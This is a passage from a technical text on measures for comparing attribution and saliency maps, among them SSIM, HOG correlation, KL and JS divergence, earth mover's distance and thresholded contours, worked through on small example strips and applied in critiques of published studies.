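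Two further measures, Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement, use a set of features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Its published formula is unsuitable for maps with many ties because it checks only whether the lower-numbered feature in each pair is more important, so it treats a tie as if that feature were less important. The agreement between A and B is therefore 0.5 if we number the pixels from left to right and 0.7 if we number them from right to left.

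Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, they compared the top five features. They counted disagreement as non-trivial if agreement was below 0.75. This threshold is barely above chance for feature agreement, because two random sets of five features out of seven share 0.71 of their features on average and never less than 0.6. It is far more demanding for rank agreement, where the value expected by chance is 1/7, or 0.14.

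Their other results are less open to this objection. On COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant. On news texts, they compared the methods' top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, although chance would give only about 0.02. The gradient and gradient-times-input methods had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the 0.25 or so expected by chance.

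Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of image predictions made by the network ResNet-18, and the scores differed greatly between superpixels, which are patches of an image, and single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method, both rate superpixels. They had a feature agreement of 0.95, a rank agreement of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Over single pixels, the Spearman correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

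Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the contrast, but the two comparisons also involve different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to images with some patches switched off, so we expect them to agree more than many other pairs. Large superpixels also mean fewer features, which raises chance agreement on the top-k measures. A fairer test would average the integrated-gradients and SmoothGrad maps over the same superpixels before comparing them.

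Krishna and colleagues also argue that top-k measures have no useful meaning for single pixels, so they did not apply them to the gradient-based maps. Ghorbani and colleagues did apply such a measure to single pixels, the top-1,000 overlap. Their random-noise result gives some support to the objection, since individual pixels left the top set while the broad pattern remained.

In a second study, 25 people looked at five pairs of COMPAS explanations that conflicted strongly according to the measures. In 68% of responses, they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This offers some support for the measures, but the study included no pairs with high scores, so it can't show whether perceived agreement rises with the score. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of these relied on personal rules of thumb to choose between explanations,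 and another 36% described no clear way of choosing.

Research on language models had already found that explanation methods can disagree. *Order in the Court* (2021) used rank correlation to compare LIME, integrated gradients, three other attribution methods and explanations based on attention weights. In most cases, none of them agreed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adopted the six measures from Krishna and colleagues and made consensus between explanations a training objective. Higher agreement after such training is not independent evidence that the explanations are correct, because the training rewards agreement.

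### Structural similarity

Engineers developed the structural similarity index (SSIM) to predict how viewers would judge the quality of a distorted picture. It compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels, in four steps:

1. Place a window of the same size at the same position on both maps.
2. Calculate the mean of each map inside the window (μₐ and μ_b), the variances (σₐ² and σ_b²) and the covariance (σₐb), which is positive if the two maps tend to rise and fall together.
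3. Combine them in the formula below.
4. Move the window across the maps and average the results.

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁) / (μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)] × [(2σₐb + C₂) / (σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)]

The first factor compares the local means and is 1 if they are equal. The second compares the local patterns and equals the Pearson correlation inside the window if the two variances are equal and C₂ is negligible. The score is 1 for identical maps and can fall to −1.

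If we scale the strips' values to run from 0 to 1 and treat all five pixels as one window, SSIM is 0.04 for A and B and −0.73 for A and C, the same as the Pearson correlations. For A and D it is 0.93, slightly lower than the Pearson correlation because D has a lower mean after scaling.

The window size can change these scores considerably. With windows of three pixels, SSIM is 0.11 for A and B, −0.35 for A and C and 0.55 for A and D. The score for A and D drops because two of the three windows exclude the shared peak, and D's values in those windows are much lower than A's. Typical windows for photographs are 8×8 pixels, or 11×11 with more weight in the middle. Adebayo and colleagues used a width of 5 for their attribution maps.

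The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. They are usually set to (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values, so for a map from 0 to 1, C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. They hardly affect the score in windows with a strong pattern, but they determine it in windows where both maps are almost flat.

Suppose a window contains the values (0.002, 0, 0.002, 0) in one map and (0.002, 0.004, 0.002, 0.004) in the other. The means are 0.001 and 0.003, and both variances are 0.000001. The covariance is −0.000001, negative because one map rises wherever the other falls. Without the constants, the factors would be 0.6 and −1, and SSIM would be −0.6. With the constants, the factors are 0.96 and almost 1, and SSIM is 0.96.

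SSIM gives a window a score near 1 when both images are almost flat there and close in value. This is reasonable for photographs, since nobody could see such small differences, but an attribution map may be close to zero over most of the image. If 80% of the windows are close to zero in both maps and the others score 0 on average, SSIM for the whole map is about 0.8, which mostly reflects the shared background.

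Enlarged Grad-CAM maps are also nearly flat at the scale of a small window. Stretching a 7×7 grid to 224×224 pixels puts neighbouring grid values 32 pixels apart. If a map rises by 0.3 over this distance, its variance along five pixels is 0.00018, well below C₂. Two such maps with the same mean in this window but opposite slopes have an SSIM of about 0.44.

A wrong value for L can make the measure useless. L is 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. If it stays at 255 for maps that run from 0 to 1, C₂ becomes 58.5, which is far larger than any variance in the maps. Strips A and C then have an SSIM of 0.99, even though their peaks are at opposite ends.

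SSIM can also give a high score to signed maps that are opposites. If the local means have opposite signs, the first factor is negative, and if the patterns are opposite as well, the second is also negative, so their product is positive. For example, when A and −A are scaled by their largest absolute value, with L = 2 for the range from −1 to 1, and compared as a single window, their SSIM is 0.97, although their Pearson correlation is −1. Noisy maps with local means near zero are less prone to this error, although noise itself lowers their SSIM.

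### Correlation of oriented gradients

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) describe the outlines in an image. The gradient here is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the derivative of the network's score. It has a direction and a strength at each pixel. The method divides the map into square cells and, in each cell, adds up the strengths for each range of directions. For example, a cell with a strong vertical edge has a high total for horizontal change. The method then normalises the totals across neighbouring cells and joins them into one list.

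Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps by calculating the Pearson correlation between the maps' lists, using cells of 16×16 pixels. The result ranges from −1 to 1. The strips can't illustrate this measure because a map one pixel high has only one direction of change.

HOG pools the pixels in each cell, so a small shift within a cell affects HOG correlation less than pixel-wise correlation. The normalisation reduces differences in contrast, so the faint outline of an unimportant object may count about as much as the strong outline of an important one. Standard HOG treats opposite gradient directions as the same, so a bright patch on a dark background has the same histogram as a dark patch on a bright one. A signed map and its negative therefore have a HOG correlation of 1.

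This insensitivity to sign is consistent with the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. HOG similarity still reflected the outline of a bird visible in the integrated-gradients maps after the signed Spearman correlation had fallen to zero.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested their measures on random noise. When they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random values from a normal distribution, the average Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation were all within 0.002 of zero. For pairs of maps filled with random values from a uniform distribution, however, the HOG correlation averaged 0.08. These baselines are weak because most attribution maps are much smoother than pure noise.

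### When the measures disagree

The table lists the scores of A against the other three strips. MSE and the shift of the centre of mass are distances, so lower values mean greater similarity.

| Measure | A and B (shifted) | A and C (mirrored) | A and D (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, original values | 10 | 18 | 187 |
| MSE, each strip divided by its sum | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.04 | −0.73 | 0.96 |
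| Spearman correlation | 0.13 | −0.95 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift of the centre of mass, in pixels | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| SSIM, one window of five pixels | 0.04 | −0.73 | 0.93 |
| SSIM, windows of three pixels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.55 |

Of the six pairs, A and D are the most alike on every measure except the MSE of the original values, which is lowest for A and B. The correlations between A and B are close to zero, although a user might say that both maps highlight the same object. For such a user, tolerance for small shifts, which smoothing both maps first would provide, matters more than the choice between Pearson and Spearman.

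Real maps can produce equally large differences between measures. In *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes*, Echevarrieta-Catalan, Ribas-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) modified a vision transformer with units inspired by astrocytes, brain cells that regulate the signals between neurons. For 2,982 images, they compared Grad-CAM maps from the original and modified networks with maps of the regions people had marked as important. With the modification, average SSIM rose from 0.262 to 0.436, but average Spearman correlation rose only from 0.370 to 0.378, and its median stayed at 0.401.

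Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues searched 405 combinations of settings and picked the best one separately for each measure, so the two gains come from differently tuned networks. Even the settings that maximised Spearman correlation raised it by just 0.008, and part of that gain may come from choosing the best of so many attempts. Both gains were statistically significant, but with a sample this large, even a very small effect can be significant.

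The added units strengthen high activations in the network and suppress low ones. If this makes the background of the network's maps darker and flatter, and the human maps are dark there too, SSIM would rise even if the rank order of the pixels barely changed. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues don't test this explanation. One test would be to calculate SSIM separately for windows where the human map is flat and windows where it isn't.

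## Measures that treat each map as a distribution over the image

Distribution-based measures compare how two maps divide a total of 1 among the pixels. To prepare maps a and b, we divide each by its sum, so pixel i holds the shares:

pᵢ = aᵢ / Σaⱼ and qᵢ = bᵢ / Σbⱼ

Strip A becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), C becomes (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and D becomes about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02, 0, 0). *Metrics for Saliency Models Validation* (Mancas and Riche, 2025) also classes Pearson and Spearman correlation as distribution-based, but neither coefficient requires values that sum to 1.

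In a fixation map, a pixel's share is roughly the proportion of looking that fell on it. In an integrated-gradients map without negative values, it is the fraction of the change in the model's score attributed to that pixel. The values in gradient and Grad-CAM maps don't add up to a meaningful total, so their shares only describe how bright each pixel is relative to the rest.

A share can't be negative, so converting a signed map to a distribution loses information. Setting negatives to 0 turns the strip (4, 2, −5, 0, 0) into the shares (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0, 0), which removes the pixel with the largest absolute attribution. The strip (4, 2, 0, 0, 0) has the same shares, so every measure in this section would show perfect agreement between the two strips. A researcher can limit this loss by comparing the positive and negative parts as two separate pairs of distributions. It also helps to report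 the fraction of the summed absolute values that was dropped, which here is 5/11, or 45%.

### Histogram intersection

Histogram intersection, which gaze researchers call SIM, adds up the smaller of the two shares at each pixel:

SIM = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

SIM runs from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. For A and B, the smaller shares are 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which add up to a SIM of 0.4. SIM is 0.1 for A and C and 0.82 for A and D.

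*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, by Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, gives an equivalent formula for SIM, 1 − ½Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, so 1 − SIM is the share of importance that would have to move to turn one map into the other. That share is 60% for A and B, 90% for A and C, and 18% for A and D.

SIM is very sensitive to blur. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues varied the width of a correctly placed predicted spot. SIM reached its maximum only when the width matched the reference exactly, and it dropped more sharply than the other measures when the spot was narrower or wider. In the strips, comparing A with a copy of itself smoothed over three pixels gives a SIM of 0.87 and a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

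### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution serves as a substitute for another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the reference and q the substitute. The result is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The unit is the nat with the natural logarithm and the bit with a base-2 logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A pixel where p is 0 contributes nothing.

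A pixel where q is 0 and p is not makes the whole divergence infinite. The first pixel does this for A and B, since A has 60% of its importance there and B has none. Software avoids the infinity by replacing zeros with a small floor, and the choice of floor then determines the score. Without rescaling B to sum to 1 again, KL(A‖B) is:

- 3.5 nats with a floor of 10⁻³;
- 11.8 nats with a floor of 10⁻⁹;
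- 21.0 nats with a floor of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues used.

The mirrored strip C scores 5.5 nats with a floor of 10⁻³. If one paper used that floor for C and another used 10⁻⁹ for B, the shifted map would seem further from A than the mirrored one. KL(A‖D) is 0.12 nats with any of these floors because D has no zeros where A has importance.

A zero in a probability map means that an event is impossible, so an infinite penalty makes sense if the event happens. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that a zero in an ordinary saliency map may only mean "less salient". Grad-CAM maps contain many exact zeros, and none of them means that an event is impossible. Saving a map as an 8-bit image can add more zeros, because the file stores only 256 levels and values below about 0.2% of the maximum round to 0. This rounding may also erase a floor that someone added before saving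 the map.

The divergence also depends on the direction. With a floor of 10⁻³, KL(A‖B) is 3.5 nats but KL(B‖A) is only 1.2, because A is empty at just one pixel where B is not, and that pixel holds only 10% of B's importance. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend adding the two directions when neither map is the ground truth, as is usually the case with two attribution maps.

Some papers also use "KL" for a different calculation, which compares a histogram of the saliency values at fixated locations with a histogram of those at non-fixated locations. Scores from the two calculations aren't comparable.

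### Jensen-Shannon divergence and chi-square distance

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the floor by comparing each map with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average is positive wherever either map is, so no term is infinite. The result doesn't depend on the order of the maps, and in bits it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the maps and then draws a pixel with probability equal to its share of that map. The JS divergence is the information that the pixel gives about which map it came from. It is 0.42 bits for A and B, 0.04 for A and D, and 0.90 for A and C, where a single pixel nearly always identifies the map.

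The chi-square distance weights each squared difference by the importance at that pixel:

χ² = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / (pᵢ + qᵢ)

Pixels that are empty in both maps count as 0. The distance runs from 0 to 2, although some authors halve it. It is 0.90 for A and B, 1.80 for A and C, and 0.10 for A and D. A difference of 0.02 between a pixel's shares in the two maps adds 0.02 to the distance if the shares are 0.02 and 0, but only 0.0004 if they are 0.50 and 0.48. Both differences would affect SIM equally.

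Half the chi-square distance is 0.45, 0.90 and 0.05 for the three pairs, very close to the JS divergence. For any two distributions, the JS divergence in bits is between 36% and 50% of the chi-square distance, so reporting both adds little.

### Earth mover's distance

The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats one map as piles of earth and the other as holes of the same total volume. It is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work means the amount moved times the distance:

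EMD = min Σ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here fᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. No amount may be negative, the amounts leaving pixel i must add up to pᵢ, and those arriving at pixel j must add up to qⱼ.

To turn A into B, 0.3 of the total can move one pixel, 0.2 two pixels and 0.1 three pixels, all from the first pixel. The work is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, which equals the one-pixel shift between the strips. The EMD is 3 pixels between A and C and 0.26 pixels between A and D.

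The other measures in this section, SIM, KL, JS and chi-square, have no distance term. Each is a sum over pixels, and each pixel's contribution depends only on the two maps' shares there, so rearranging the pixels of both maps in the same way would not change the score. A shift changes the scores while the bright regions still overlap, which is why B scores better than C. Once the regions no longer overlap, moving them further apart has no effect. The strip (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a SIM of 0 and a JS divergence of 1 bit with both (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), but its EMD is 1 pixel in the first case and 4 in the second.

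For A and the other three strips, the EMD equals the shift in the centre of mass. In general it can be larger but never smaller. The strips (5, 0, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) have the same centre of mass, but turning one into the other requires moving half the importance two pixels left and half two pixels right, so the EMD is 2.

This behaviour is a disadvantage when a map has several peaks. Suppose the reference has three equal peaks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A map with a single spot at the centre of the triangle has an EMD of 0.58 side lengths, while one with a single spot on a peak has an EMD of 0.67. Bylinskii and colleagues call this hedging, because a guess between the peaks scores better than one that finds some of them.

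The calculation is also slow, because two maps of 224×224 pixels allow about 2.5 billion moves. Bylinskii and colleagues first shrank their maps to 1/32 of the original size, which would turn a 224×224 map into a 7×7 grid and leave 2,401 possible moves. A Grad-CAM map that started as a 7×7 grid would lose little. The unit of distance changes with the size of the map, so a published EMD needs a unit, such as pixels of the original image or a percentage of its width.

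### Information gain over a baseline

Information gain measures how much better a map predicts fixations than a baseline map that ignores the image's content. The baseline is usually a blurred spot at the centre of the image, which accounts for centre bias. If the map gives pixel i the share qᵢ and the baseline gives it sᵢ, the gain is the average of log₂(qᵢ/sᵢ) over the fixated pixels. A gain of 1 bit means that the map's shares at those pixels are, on geometric average, twice the baseline's.

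For two attribution maps, we can use the shares of a reference map p as weights in place of fixations:

IG = Σ pᵢ log₂(qᵢ / sᵢ) = KL(p‖s) − KL(p‖q), in bits

With A as the reference, D as the map under test and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) as a centred baseline, the information gain is 1.35 bits. With a flat baseline it falls to 0.85 bits, because A peaks at the edge and the flat baseline predicts it better than the centred one. Information gain thus removes what centre bias alone would explain, but, like KL, it is sensitive to the floor used for zeros. The gain for B over the centred baseline is −3.6 bits with a floor of 10⁻³ and −15.5 bits with a floor of 10⁻⁹.

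The table compares A with the other strips. SIM is a similarity, and the rest are distances or divergences.

| Measure | A and B (shifted) | A and C (mirrored) | A and D (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| KL from A, floor 10⁻³, in nats | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.12 |
| KL from A, floor 10⁻⁹, in nats | 11.8 | 18.0 | 0.12 |
| JS divergence, in bits | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Chi-square distance | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
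| EMD, in pixels | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |

### Misses, false alarms and sparse maps

The strips rank in the same order in all six rows, but on real maps the measures can differ sharply. Bylinskii and colleagues tested them on 300 photographs, each with the fixations of 39 people who had looked at it for two seconds. In each fixation map, they set randomly chosen pixels with above-average values to 0, then compared the altered map with the original. To put the measures on one scale, they expressed each loss in score as a percentage of the gap between the best possible score and the score of a flat map.

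| Measure | 25% of pixels removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| Pearson correlation | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| SIM | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| Information gain | 114% | 237% | 352% |
| KL divergence | 122% | 270% | 391% |

A loss above 100% means that the damaged map scored worse than a flat one. KL and information gain therefore rank a map that is correct at three-quarters of the important pixels below a map with no information, largely because the floor is tiny. EMD hardly changes because the holes are scattered and can be filled by moving mass from nearby pixels. It would rise far more if a whole distant region were missing.

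The experiment tested only misses. Bylinskii and colleagues also state that SIM penalises misses more than false alarms, although swapping the maps doesn't change the result. Both can be true because each map is divided by its sum. Suppose the reference has 100 equally important pixels. A map that finds 50 of them and nothing else has a SIM of 0.5. A map that finds all 100 and adds 50 wrong ones has a SIM of 0.67, and would need 100 wrong ones to fall to 0.5.

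Pearson correlation behaves similarly. In a large image, it is about 0.71 for the first map and 0.82 for the second, although Bylinskii and colleagues describe it as treating both errors equally. KL differs far more between the maps, since it is infinite for the first without a floor and only 0.41 nats for the second.

Bylinskii and colleagues also scored four simple predictions of where people look.

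| Prediction | SIM | Pearson correlation | KL, in nats | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer's fixation map | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
| A blurred spot in the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| The fixation map of another image | 0.34 | 0.20 | 6.12 | 4.59 |
| A flat map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

One person's fixation map is accurate, and it is the best of the four by Pearson correlation and EMD. It is the worst by KL because it is sparse and has zeros where other people looked. The flat map has no zeros and comes second by KL, although it is last on the other three measures. KL and EMD therefore favour opposite kinds of map. The result of comparing a sparse gradient map with a diffuse Grad-CAM map can depend on this difference in form, whatever objects the maps highlight.

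They suggest KL or information gain for maps designed as probabilities and for tasks where avoiding misses is important, and EMD where the exact location matters less. For a benchmark that accepts any kind of map, they recommend Pearson correlation or its counterpart for individual fixations, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS). NSS scales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and averages its values at the fixated pixels.

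### Why no single map is best on every measure

Kümmerer and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true distribution of fixations would have to submit different maps to different measures to get the best score on each. Poor predictions are therefore not the only reason that measures disagree.

A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose each viewer looks at one pixel, and two-thirds of viewers choose the first, so the true distribution is (⅔, ⅓). If we score maps against one viewer at a time, the true distribution has an average SIM of 0.56, but the map (1, 0), which gives the second pixel no probability, averages 0.67. By KL, the true distribution is the best possible map, and (1, 0) has an infinite average divergence. With many viewers in each reference map, the reference itself approaches (⅔, ⅓), and both measures favor the true distribution. Kümmerer and colleagues likewise find that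 the best map for SIM depends on the number of fixations per image.

They derive the best map for each measure from the true distribution:

- For NSS and information gain, it is the distribution itself.
- For KL, it is the distribution blurred as much as the fixation map. The same map is nearly optimal for Pearson correlation.
- For SIM, there is no general formula, and a numerical search finds a map slightly sparser than the blurred one.
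- For AUC, which measures how well a map ranks fixated pixels above others, any map with the same pixel order will do.
- For shuffled AUC, a version that corrects for centre bias, it is the distribution divided by the typical distribution over all images.

To check these results, Kümmerer and colleagues invented a distribution, drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it and scored all the maps on seven measures. Each map scored best on the measures they had derived it for, and no map scored best on all seven.

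The researchers then tested six gaze-prediction models on 1,003 photographs. With the models' original maps, the rankings differed from one measure to another. When they converted each model's output to a probability distribution and derived a separate map for each measure, all seven rankings agreed, with DeepGaze II first. Using the map derived for SIM instead of the blurred one raised SIM by only 0.006 on average, but even a gain that small can matter, because the top five models on a public benchmark were within 0.02 of one another.

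This solution doesn't fully apply to attribution maps, because it relies on a distribution that produces observable fixations. The argument still matters when comparing attribution maps with gaze, since a low score may mean that a map has the wrong blur or sparseness for the measure, even if it highlights the right places.

### Which measures are redundant

Reporting several measures that always rank maps alike gives a false impression of independent support. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the gaze models on their benchmark by each measure and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings. NSS, Pearson correlation, AUC, EMD and SIM formed a cluster, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.98. KL and information gain agreed closely with each other but had the lowest correlations with the other measures. Shuffled AUC also fell outside the cluster, because it penalises models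 that predict centre bias.

An earlier study by Riche and colleagues, summarised by Bylinskii and colleagues, compared 12 measures using 12 models and a different set of images. It also found that KL and shuffled AUC differed most from the other measures, while AUC, NSS, Pearson correlation and SIM formed one cluster. Emami and Hoberock tested how well nine measures distinguish a human fixation map from a random one. NSS and Pearson correlation did best and KL did worst. This is a narrow test, but the result fits the fact that KL heavily penalises sparse human maps.

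EMD's place in the main cluster is surprising, because it is the only measure there that takes distance into account. Bylinskii and colleagues give two likely reasons. EMD rewards centre bias, as other measures in the cluster do, and the models of the time mostly missed objects completely rather than misplacing them slightly. The second reason might not hold for attribution maps, because two methods often highlight the same object a few pixels apart. EMD could then differ considerably from SIM or Pearson correlation.

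The clusters also depend on the models. Bylinskii and colleagues report that the measures agree much more once models have the same blur, scale and centre bias, so much of the disagreement comes from differences in these properties. Model rankings are based on scores averaged over many images, so two measures from the same cluster can still rank a single pair of maps differently.

### Three architectures and human gaze

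Stefani and colleagues used two distribution-based measures and Pearson correlation to compare attribution maps with human gaze. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network; a vision transformer, which relates image patches to one another; and Vision Mamba, which reads the patches in sequence and updates an internal state. They trained the networks to classify images, not to imitate gaze.

The gaze data came from 25 non-experts who classified pictures of similar bird species, one radiologist who read 1,083 chest X-rays, and 20 people who freely viewed 120 photographs of faces. Stefani and colleagues set negative values to 0 and applied min-max scaling before they converted the attribution and gaze maps to shares. Their scores are 1 minus the JS divergence, 1 minus the chi-square distance (without the factor ½, so this score runs from −1 to 1) and the Pearson correlation. The table gives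 averages for the test images.

| Images | Network and attribution method | JS similarity | Chi-square similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer, LRP | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba, LRP | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Transformer, LRP | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
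| Faces | Mamba, LRP | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Chest X-rays | Transformer, LRP | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays | Mamba, LRP | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, with different rules for each architecture. Score-CAM, which is related to Grad-CAM, masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by how much the mask affects the class score.

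On birds and faces, all three measures rank ResNet-50 first, the transformer second and Mamba last. On chest X-rays, Mamba ranks first by JS and chi-square similarity but has the lowest Pearson correlation, which is close to zero.

Stefani and colleagues conclude that Mamba's maps highlight the correct region but not the correct intensities within it. However, two nearly flat maps can produce the same pattern of scores. The strips (22, 18, 22, 18, 20) and (22, 22, 18, 18, 20) have a JS similarity of 0.997, a chi-square similarity of 0.992 and a Pearson correlation of 0, yet the only region they share is the whole strip. If the maps shared a correct but unevenly shaded region on a dark background, the correlation would normally be positive, because both would be brighter inside the region than outside. Scoring a flat map against the same gaze maps would show how much of the similarity comes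 from spread alone, but Stefani and colleagues don't report this control.

The same doubt applies to another of their conclusions. On chest X-rays, they found that freezing most of the transformer during training raised JS similarity from 0.48 to 0.65, which they take as a sign of better explanations. But the Pearson correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and the network's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

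The published JS similarities also can't come from the formula in the paper. The JS divergence in bits is never more than half the chi-square distance, so a chi-square similarity of 0.47 implies a JS similarity of at least 0.74, yet the table has 0.61 for Grad-CAM on birds. Sixteen of the 18 test-set averages break this limit. The published values fit the square root of the divergence in nats, which a common function in the SciPy library returns by default. If Stefani and colleagues used this function, the order of the networks is probably unchanged, but maps with no overlap would score 0.17 instead of 0, and readers can't compare the values with JS similarities from other papers.

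Even where the measures agree, the results can't isolate the effect of the architecture, because each network has its own attribution method. On chest X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raises ResNet-50's JS similarity by 0.19, about three times the gap between its Grad-CAM score and the transformer's.

Stefani and colleagues also compared the networks' maps with one another, using Grad-CAM for ResNet-50. On birds and faces, ResNet-50 and the transformer are the most similar pair by all three measures, with Pearson correlations of 0.74 and 0.70, respectively. On chest X-rays, the ranking depends on the measure. JS similarity is higher for ResNet-50 and Mamba (0.54) than for ResNet-50 and the transformer (0.39), but Pearson correlation is lower (−0.01 versus 0.22).

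## Contour lines and thresholded regions

A contour line reduces an attribution map to an outline around its brighter parts. We can compare two maps by the areas inside their outlines or by the distance between the outlines. Both methods require choosing where to draw the outlines, and this choice can affect the result more than the choice of measure.

### From level sets to contour lines

The level set of a map at level t contains every pixel with a value of t or more:

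L(t) = {i : aᵢ ≥ t}

The contour line at t is the boundary of this set. On a pixel grid this boundary is a staircase, so drawing software usually interpolates between the pixels to get a smooth curve.

Level sets are nested, because a pixel with a value of at least 3 also has a value of at least 1. Contour lines at different levels therefore never cross. For strip A, (6, 3, 1, 0, 0), the level set is the first pixel at level 6, the first two pixels at level 3, the first three at level 1 and the whole strip at level 0.

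The map can be rebuilt exactly from the full collection of its level sets. Each pixel's value is the highest level whose set contains that pixel (Tepper, Musé and Almansa, 2012, *On the Role of Contrast and Regularity in Perceptual Boundary Saliency*). For example, the second pixel of A is in the set for level 3 but not in the set for any higher level, so its value is 3.

If we drop the levels and keep only the sets, we keep only the ranking of the pixels. Strip D, (36, 9, 1, 0, 0), has the same four sets as A, at levels 36, 9, 1 and 0. Two maps have the same level sets exactly when they rank the pixels identically, which is also when their Spearman correlation is 1. Tepper and colleagues use level sets to describe photographs because a camera's contrast setting changes the levels but not the sets.

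Drawing only a few contour lines loses much of a saliency map's detail. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, draw five lines at equally spaced values from a base level to the map's maximum. With a base of 0.2 on a map from 0 to 1, the lines mark 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A viewer can tell the value of a pixel between two lines to within 0.2 but can't see any differences below the base level.

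The position of a contour line can look more exact than it is. If a map's values change by a small amount, the line moves by about that amount divided by the local slope. For example, if an enlarged Grad-CAM map rises by 0.3 over 32 pixels, a change of 0.03 in its values moves the line by about 3 pixels. Where the map rises by only 0.03 over the same distance, the same change moves the line by about 32 pixels.

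### Four ways to choose a level

Researchers commonly set the level in one of four ways:

- As a fraction of the maximum, often half. Zhao and colleagues use the midpoint between a map's minimum and maximum, which is the same level if the minimum is 0.
- As the mean plus one standard deviation. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, do this for gradient maps, after taking absolute values.
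- By a fixed share of the area. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, outline the top 5%, 10% and 15% of pixels. These are top-k sets drawn as regions.
- By a fixed share of the total attribution. The region is the smallest one that holds, say, 70% of the map's sum, so the map can't have negative values.

The table shows the pixels that each rule selects from three of the strips.

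| Rule | A | B (shifted) | D (squared) | IoU of A and B | IoU of A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top 40% of the area | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 70% of the total | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The IoU of 0.5 between the half-maximum regions of A and D depends on the level set including values equal to t. The second pixel of A is exactly half the maximum, so a strict inequality would exclude it. Both regions would then consist of the first pixel alone, and the IoU would be 1. Published code differs on which inequality it uses. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), an analysis of segmentation measures, uses a strict inequality for its fixed levels and an inclusive one when it sweeps through many levels.

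The rule based on the standard deviation can fail on large objects. If a map is 1 on 60% of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. No pixel reaches their sum, 1.09, so the region is empty. An area rule has the opposite problem, because it outlines 10% of the image even if the map is nearly flat.

The level can also be chosen from data. *AutoThreshold* (2026), a paper on turning continuous predictions into masks, compares a fixed level of 0.5 with one chosen on validation images and with Otsu's method, which splits each map's values into two groups that differ as much as possible. The paper uses the level that scores best against the true mask only as an upper bound, because that level is unknown in practice.

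### Two Gaussian maps

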